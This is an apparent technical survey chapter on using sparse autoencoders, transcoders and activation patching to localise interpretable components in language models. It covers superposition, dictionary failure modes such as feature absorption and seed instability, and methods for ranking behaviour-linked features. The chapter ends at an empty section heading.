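# Using sparse autoencoder features to localise interpretable components inside language models

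## What it means to localise a component, and what a sparse autoencoder adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a short list of learned features. Many of these features track something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or text inside parentheses. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, researchers use the features to localise, which means finding the part of a model that carries a concept or produces a behaviour. Before SAEs, researchers looked for such parts among the units a model already has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the SAE itself to decades of work on sparse coding.

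### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking a linear projection of this stream, computing something from it, and adding the result back. Most later work follows this description. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

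Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head reads information from the residual stream at earlier positions and adds it to the stream at the current one. Because the heads add their outputs independently, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the size of the stream.

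A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Inside the MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so there is some reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical outputs but different coordinates.

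### Three claims under one word

The claim that a model's refusals are localised at a certain layer can mean, at its weakest, that information about refusal is readable there. To test this, a researcher collects activations from prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, then trains a classifier (a "probe") to tell them apart. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which uses refusal as its running example, argues that a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer. The probe might succeed because an earlier layer holds some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. Probes therefore produce many false positives, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes in its survey of the parts of a network to which researchers assign causal roles.

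A stronger claim is that the model uses the information at that place. To support it, a researcher has to change the model's activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation means setting a component's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching means replacing the activation with its value on another input. Steering means increasing a feature's activation, or adding a direction to the model's activations, to push the output a chosen way.

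Patching is the most selective of these, as an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, makes clear. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also carry the facts that the prompt is in English and concerns a location, and ablating a component does damage if the component matters to any of this. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" picks out the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would pick out where the model keeps the language. The size of the shift is the indirect effect:

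$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the component, $z_1$ is its natural value, and $z_2$ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. $m$ is an output measure, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

A component may contribute to the output even when its measured indirect effect is small. If either of two attention heads can do a job, ablating one barely changes the output; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect removed by ablation. The result also depends on the direction of patching. Patching values from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while patching normal values into a run on the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

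Large patching effects can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can be reproduced in two dimensions. In this example, a concept appears only in the first coordinate, as (1,0) when present and (−1,0) when absent, while the later layers depend only on the second coordinate. Patching along the diagonal replaces the diagonal component of the "absent" vector with that of the "present" one. This turns (−1,0) into (0,1), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output. The diagonal then appears to be where the model represents the concept, although the unpatched model makes no use of the concept at this point.

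The strongest localisation claim is that a component does one job and little else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test this in *RAVEL* with entities that have several attributes. They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", give the candidate component the value it takes on a sentence about Tokyo, and check that the answer becomes "Asia". They then make the same change under "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should, the Isolate score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, applies the same idea to SAE features by learning which ones to copy from Tokyo to Paris so that the model's answer for Paris's country becomes Japan while its answer for the language stays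 French. Copying a whole layer's vector would score well on Cause but badly on Isolate, because it would also transfer Tokyo's other attributes. A perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes, because the model may not represent them separately.

Most disputes about localisation arise because people use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Finer scales than this are in use. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, the highest of which is an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

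### Why single neurons are poor candidates

Many neurons, the most obvious place to look, fail the third claim badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which one MLP neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks storing five features in two dimensions. When the features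 were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Shi and colleagues analyse the smallest possible case, in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01, it recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features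 become. So a feature can be present even when a linear probe for it scores low, and a method for undoing superposition needs a nonlinear step.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain it with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. How much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from superposition remains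 open, and "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear what generalises from its networks to real ones.

### The equations, and a small example

If features are sparse and lie along overlapping directions, one can try to learn the directions from activations alone. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths, and the decoder adds up directions in those proportions:

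$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants (biases), and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. There are usually more features than coordinates in $x$; the full set is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

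over a very large number of activation vectors. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes total feature strength and so drives most strengths to exactly zero, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The decoder directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could cut the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the strengths. Later variants often replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features may be active.

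After training, every activation vector splits exactly into a bias, a few features and a remainder:

$$x = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The remainder $\varepsilon(x)$ is the SAE error, and it can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

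Suppose an SAE's dictionary holds three directions of length 1, (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), with zero biases, and the activation is (3,4). In the raw coordinates, two neurons are active, at 3 and 4. The dictionary can represent the activation the same way, as 3 × (1,0) + 4 × (0,1), with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. It can also represent it as 5 × (0.6,0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the SAE's criterion favours the one with the smaller penalty, in which (3,4) is one feature at strength 5.

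The encoder still has to find that answer in a single step. Taking the inner product of (3,4) with each direction gives 3, 4 and 5, which activates all three features and reconstructs (6,8), twice the right length. Encoder rows of (1,−0.75), (−4/3,1) and (0.6,0.8) correctly return 0, 0 and 5. But given (3,0), the same encoder returns 3, 0 and 1.8. The third feature fires through interference, so the reconstruction is (4.08,1.44) and the error is (−1.08,−1.44). A bias of −1.8 on that feature would stop it firing on (3,0), but would also reduce its activation on (3,4) from 5 to 3.2. Training a real SAE involves trade-offs like this across thousands of features.

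The method assumes that the model stores information sparsely. If the text behind (3,4) contained two independent things, at strengths 3 and 4, the penalty would still favour the single feature. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a trained SAE shows only that its sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, not that the set is unique.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps with localisation by providing a finite list of directions to test. An activation space contains infinitely many directions, so researchers cannot patch them all. A probe, or a direction computed from the difference between two groups of prompts, narrows the search only if the researcher already has a concept in mind and labelled examples of it. An SAE proposes candidates without labels, and the researcher can then ablate or patch them one at a time. Because the SAE's training objective does not refer to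 the model's output, a feature may describe the text without playing any part in the model's computation. For the same reason, an effect on the output when a feature is ablated or patched is independent evidence that the feature plays a part in that computation.

### The 2023 papers

Both papers that established the method appeared in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two Pythia models and used the features to localise a behaviour. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is the other name. They changed that name, recorded the feature strengths $\bar{f}_i$ on the changed sentence, and patched a chosen set $F$ of features into the original run:

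$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} (\bar{f}_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

Patching changes only the chosen features and leaves the SAE error unchanged. SAE features required fewer patches and smaller edits than principal components, the standard way to describe a dataset's main directions of variation, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed sentence. The sparser dictionaries could not get as close in the end because they had lost more of the activation.

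Bricken and colleagues split the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096. Their best-known feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so searching neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. Another Arabic-script feature fired instead on the Arabic prefix "al-", so the match between feature and concept was not one to one.

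### What there is to locate

SAE features are one kind of component among several, and how much a localisation can explain depends on the kind chosen. Whole layers and MLP blocks are few enough for even slow experiments to cover them all, but each does so many things that finding a concept in one gives little information about how the model handles it. Mueller and colleagues recommend them as starting points. Attention heads are also few enough to test one by one, and they are natural candidates when a behaviour depends on moving information between tokens, though almost all of them have several roles. Neurons are far more numerous but can still be enumerated, while sets of neurons are too many to enumerate in practice, since n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. A single SAE feature is as fine-grained as a neuron and usually easier to name, but it depends on a second network that has to be trained and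 that leaves out part of the activation.

Researchers can combine components into larger ones. A feature group is a set of SAE features, often from several layers, that a researcher treats as one unit. A circuit is a small set of components, along with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues traced an early example backwards from a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, ablating features in each earlier layer to see which ones contributed to it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, people who report a circuit usually claim only that it is enough for the behaviour on the prompts they tried. They leave open whether a smaller circuit would be enough.

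## Choosing the place in the model and the dictionary

An SAE reconstructs the activation vector at one place in the model, so a researcher has to choose that place before looking for a component. The usual choices in each transformer layer are the residual stream after the layer, the output of the attention block, and the output of the MLP block. This choice limits what a feature can later be evidence for.

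### Three places to attach an SAE

The residual stream gives the widest view. Whatever earlier layers have passed on at a token's position is in that vector, so an SAE there can pick up a concept no matter which part of the model produced it. For the same reason, the feature does not show which part that was. Because the stream $x$ is a running sum, a feature with encoder row $e$ responds to the token vector $x_0$ and the outputs of all earlier attention blocks ($a_l$) and MLP blocks ($m_l$) together:

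$$e \cdot x = e \cdot x_0 + \sum_l e \cdot a_l + \sum_l e \cdot m_l$$

A large total in the residual stream could come from one block ten layers back or from small contributions by many blocks. Concepts also tend to stay in the stream once written, so dictionaries at different layers contain near-duplicates. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined single-layer dictionaries into multi-layer ones and kept selecting features from different layers that represented much the same concept. A residual-stream feature at layer 12 therefore shows only that the concept is present by layer 12.

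An SAE trained on the output of an attention or MLP block covers only what that block adds to the residual stream. This ties each feature to a known block, but the dictionary misses anything the stream already carried. For attention, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) concatenate the outputs of all the heads in a layer and train one SAE on the result in *Gemma Scope*. Each decoder direction then has a separate block of coordinates for each head, which gives a first indication of which heads carry the feature.

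Reconstruction errors also do more damage in the residual stream. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the reconstructions left about the same fraction of variance unexplained in all three places, but those in the residual stream consistently worsened the model's predictions more. They suggest this is because one block's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in that output is small relative to what later layers receive.

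### Transcoders

An MLP-output SAE shows which block wrote a feature but little about how the block computed it, since the feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a patching experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP block helps to activate a feature after it. The experiment would not show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature affects the later feature on other prompts.

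Their answer is the transcoder, which takes the MLP block's input $x$ and learns to produce the block's output through a sparse set of features:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = b_d + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

The only change from an SAE is the target of the reconstruction, but it changes what a feature means. An SAE feature describes a state of the model, while a transcoder feature describes a step in its computation: when direction $e_i$ is present in the input, add direction $d_i$ to the output. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

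$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute the second once from the weights and use it for all prompts. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. However, the transcoder replaces the block, so the explanation omits anything the transcoder fails to reproduce.

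Two later designs deal with cases the plain transcoder handles badly. A skip transcoder adds a learned linear map from input to output, so its features only need to describe the nonlinear part of the block's computation. A cross-layer transcoder handles features that several MLP blocks build up together, which separate transcoders would duplicate at each layer. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on an output. However, they take a lot of compute and memory, since the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and their features no longer belong to a single block. Crosscoders apply the same idea to the residual stream, with one dictionary for the activations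 of several layers.

### Width, sparsity and the activation rule

The width of a dictionary is its number of features, which ranges from about 16,000 to a million in the main public releases. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but some of the added features are finer versions of ones already in a narrower dictionary.

The average number of features active on a token, known as L0, has a more direct effect on localisation. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured this effect on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a token. In dictionaries with a low L0, the best feature for a letter seldom fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. With a high L0, it missed fewer of the right tokens but fired on more of the wrong ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the cleanest letter features came from dictionaries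 with 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best setting varied from letter to letter. No SAE feature identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

The activation rule determines which features count as active. The SAE in the earlier numerical example used ReLU and an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of strengths). On (3,0) its third feature fired at 1.8 through interference, and lowering the bias to stop this also weakened the feature on (3,4), where its strength of 5 was correct. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so with k = 1 it gets both vectors right. But it allows every token the same number of features, regardless of how much the token involves. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so it fixes only the average number of features per token. JumpReLU learns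 a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero, leaving higher strengths unchanged; here any threshold between 1.8 and 5 would work. Matryoshka training can be combined with any of these rules. It trains nested parts of the dictionary, each larger than the last, to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general concepts into the early features.

Lieberum and colleagues found that human raters judged JumpReLU and TopK features about equally interpretable. These activation functions differ more in how reproducible their features are.

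### Public dictionaries

Training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so most researchers start from a dictionary someone else has trained. Google DeepMind (2025) released its successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Llama Scope dates from 2024, and its settings here come from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024).

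| Release | Models | Places covered | Widths | Rule and active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus three layers of 27B | All three places in every layer of 2B and 9B; transcoders for 2B | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU, several sparsity levels |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | Two per layer | TopK, 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | All three places and transcoders in every layer; crosscoders over four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | 16k and 262k in every layer, up to 1M in four | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, about 10 to 150 |
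| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | Residual stream, every layer | 32k to 128k | TopK, 50 or 100 |

Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), a smaller release, covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. It includes dictionaries for all three places in the 1.7B and 4B versions and for some residual-stream layers in the 8B. A base-model dictionary is often good enough for a chat model. Lieberum and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B's chat responses, the base dictionaries raised the prediction loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model itself.

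For finding features tied to a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262k features, of which 30 to 60 are active. For circuits, it recommends skip transcoders, with 16k features if computing power is limited.

### How a dictionary can mislead

A dictionary may divide a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. This happens because narrow features can describe an input more sparsely than a general one. In a layer-0 Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Each is easy to interpret, but someone who ablated only the lower-case feature and saw no effect on "L" words could wrongly conclude that the model handles the letter elsewhere.

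Feature absorption is harder to spot. It arises when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, so that "short" produces $p + c$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction represents this with both features active, at a total strength of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it is enough on its own, at a strength of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as exact and the sparsity penalty is smaller, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

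Chanin and colleagues found this case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the letter information. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. When they first removed the probe direction from the feature, ablation had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

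The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP block of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and only 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single dictionary leaves out real patterns. Wider dictionaries overlapped less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Leask and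 colleagues showing that changing the width also changes the features, so no one size gives a definitive list.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this instability. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. Each run seems to settle on a different set of directions within that subspace, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features firing less often.

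Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest ablation effects are often the least reproducible. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They attribute this to massive activations, a few enormous values that can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Suppose that direction is (1,0) and the activation is (100,0). One feature along (1,0) at strength 100 reconstructs it exactly, but so do two features along (0.8,0.6) and (0.8,−0.6), each at strength 62.5, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favour either solution, so different seeds end up with different ones. Ablating one of the pair leaves a sideways error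 of 37.5, which can damage the model badly even though the feature doesn't represent anything in particular. An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is 100 rather than 125. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

The two results are compatible. The features that split the dominant direction among them make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary, and Delisle and Tan find a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features. Those few features are still a problem for researchers looking for a component, who usually start at the top of the ranking.

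The last defect is SAE error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues found that this error is partly predictable, unlike random noise. A linear map from the activation explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and a linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its size. One likely reason is that the dictionary lacks some directions, which then appear in the error whenever they are present in the activation. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed sparsity in the middle layers of Gemma 2, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed about the same size, so adding features is unlikely to remove it. This part and the linearly predictable part both harmed the model's predictions in proportion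 to their size. A concept may therefore be partly represented in the error, and some circuit methods treat the error as a separate component.

Total explained variance, the usual quality score, can be high even when an SAE reconstructs activations poorly outside the first principal component. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that component unexplained. Among public dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance is about twice as high outside the first component as overall in Gemma Scope 2, and nearly the same in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In Qwen-Scope it is almost a hundred times as high, but the gap nearly disappears when the most extreme 0.8 per cent of activations are excluded, roughly as the Qwen team did in training.

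### Checking a dictionary before relying on it

Chanin and colleagues find a split by training a classifier for the concept on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when a feature is added, that feature carries part of the concept. A researcher can then ablate or patch the features as a group, or switch to a narrower dictionary if the distinction between them does not matter.

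Detecting absorption requires a linear probe, which needs labelled examples. The relevant inputs are those where the probe detects the concept but the feature does not activate. If ablating another feature on these inputs has a large effect, and the effect disappears once the probe direction is removed from that other feature, then the other feature has absorbed the concept and belongs in the component. Changing the width or L0 did not solve the problem in Chanin and colleagues' tests. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 partly because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption.

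The best way to check reproducibility is to compare the dictionary with a second one trained from a different seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some settings. The original Gemma Scope used one seed throughout, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose, so a match between its layers is weaker evidence than it appears. It also helps to train a new dictionary on plenty of data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with one of 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction came close to that of the large run, but only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the large run's. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Delisle and Tan used 5 million, so their absolute rates may not carry over to larger runs, though the gap between top-ranked and ordinary features appears within the same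 dictionaries.

A researcher with only one dictionary can compute the first principal component of the activations and drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with it is 0.01 or more. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this removed at most 4 per cent of features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. The remaining top features were also more useful. On Pythia-1.4B, patching five features from the original top 50 never switched the model between "is" and "are" to suit a changed subject without also reacting to other nouns, but with the corrected ranking it did so 31.9 per cent of the time. A correlation between a feature's strength and the length of the activation vector is a quicker warning sign. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for features of Gemma 3 4B that respond to contradictions and paradoxes, and found that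 several candidates correlated with vector length, at up to 0.91.

To assess SAE error, researchers should check how much variance the SAE explains outside the first principal component and how much prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. They should measure both on the prompts under study, because general averages can mislead. Gemma Scope's dictionaries, for example, do best on formulaic mathematics and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. During ablation or patching, researchers should keep the error in place so that the effect of removing it is not counted as an effect of the feature. If patching the error alone changes the answer, the dictionary misses part of what the model uses, and researchers can try another layer or the raw activations.

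## Finding the features tied to a behaviour

A dictionary with 16,000 or more features per layer is too large to examine by hand, so researchers first cut it to a shortlist. They can rank features by how differently they activate on contrasting texts, train a classifier limited to a few features, follow features across several fine-tuned versions of a model, or estimate how much each feature affects the output. Only the last method takes the model's output into account, so the others can also pick out features that accompany a behaviour without helping to produce it.

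### Ranking by contrast

The usual starting point is two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The simplest score for a feature is the difference between its mean activations on the two sets. Because some features vary far more than others, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, divide this difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_i$, which gives Cohen's d:

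$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{without}}}{s_i}$$

$a_i$ is the feature's highest activation in a text, which makes the score less sensitive to the text's length. Suppose feature A averages 6 on one set and 4 on the other, with a standard deviation of 5, while feature B averages 1.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the larger difference in means (2 against 1), but B has the larger Cohen's d (2 against 0.4) because its activations overlap much less between the two sets. Other scores compare how often a feature is active in each set, or measure the mutual information between its activation and the behaviour.

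A high score does not guarantee a strong effect. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with the top-ranked features under four such scores. As they raised the number of features from 100 to 1,500, steering success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. They also tested 32 sets that combined the top 50 features with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100, though a few would probably do so by luck.

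Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. Features that share a concept can score very differently even if they all have a similar effect on the output. They therefore fill part of the shortlist with features whose decoder directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. Another way to find related features is to look for ones that tend to fire together, which is called coactivation.

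### Classifiers limited to a few features

Ranking scores each feature separately, so a shortlist can fill up with features that carry the same information. A classifier limited to k features avoids this. Suppose feature A fires on 60 of 100 texts that contain a concept, feature B fires on 55 of the same 60, and feature C fires on the other 40. None of them fires on texts without the concept. Ranking by frequency puts A and B at the top, and together they identify 60 texts. A classifier limited to two features picks A and C, which together identify all 100.

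Chanin and colleagues use classifiers of this kind to check for split features. An exhaustive search is infeasible for larger sets, since a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs. A researcher would normally rank the features first and search among the best few hundred. A probe on raw activations may classify better, but it does not produce a list of features.

The method can miss features that matter for localisation. It drops B because B adds nothing to the classifier, but the model may use B as well as A. Ablating only A and C can therefore understate the concept's role.

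### Trends across fine-tuned versions

If a behaviour appears or changes during fine-tuning, researchers can compare the features of different versions of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier procedure for comparing a model before and after problematic fine-tuning, which starts by selecting the features whose activations differ most. With only two versions, researchers cannot distinguish a steady change from a jump with an unrelated cause.

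Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, instead use a series of versions of each model to study why models forget facts when fine-tuning teaches them new ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven sets of questions, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the facts were unknown to the original model. Llama's accuracy on separate questions was 33.3 per cent after training on known facts only and 17.8 per cent after training on unknown facts only.

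MoRFI then looks for features in the middle layer whose average activation rises or falls steadily across the seven versions. It resamples the questions 1,000 times and applies two tests for a trend to each resample. A feature qualifies only if it passes both tests and ranks among the 1,000 largest changes in every resample. This left between 160 and 713 rising or falling features per model, or 0.5 to 2.2 per cent of the dictionary.

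This method can give different results from comparing only the first and last versions. Suppose feature A averages 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0 across the seven versions, while feature B rises evenly from 1.0 to 2.2. A changes more between the first version and the last (2.0 against 1.2), but its rank correlation with the share of unknown facts is only 0.32, so MoRFI drops it and keeps B, which has a rank correlation of 1. On the real models, MoRFI's list shared only 18 to 41 per cent of its features with an equally long list based on the difference between the first and last versions.

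The next step is to use each remaining feature to steer the version trained only on unknown facts. The best feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8 per cent. Among the highest-ranked features from the endpoint comparison that MoRFI rejected, only 11 to 33 per cent improved accuracy, depending on the model. The best MoRFI feature beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 comparisons, but this test favours MoRFI because its best feature came from hundreds of candidates and the best rejected one came from 40.

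Dimakopoulos and colleagues also point out that successful steering does not show that these features cause the forgetting. The steering changed the activations 1.9 to 4.1 times as much as the fine-tuning had, so it did not simply restore the earlier state. Llama's best result came from suppressing a feature that had already weakened as the share of unknown facts grew, which moved the feature further from its earlier value.

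### Estimating the causal effect

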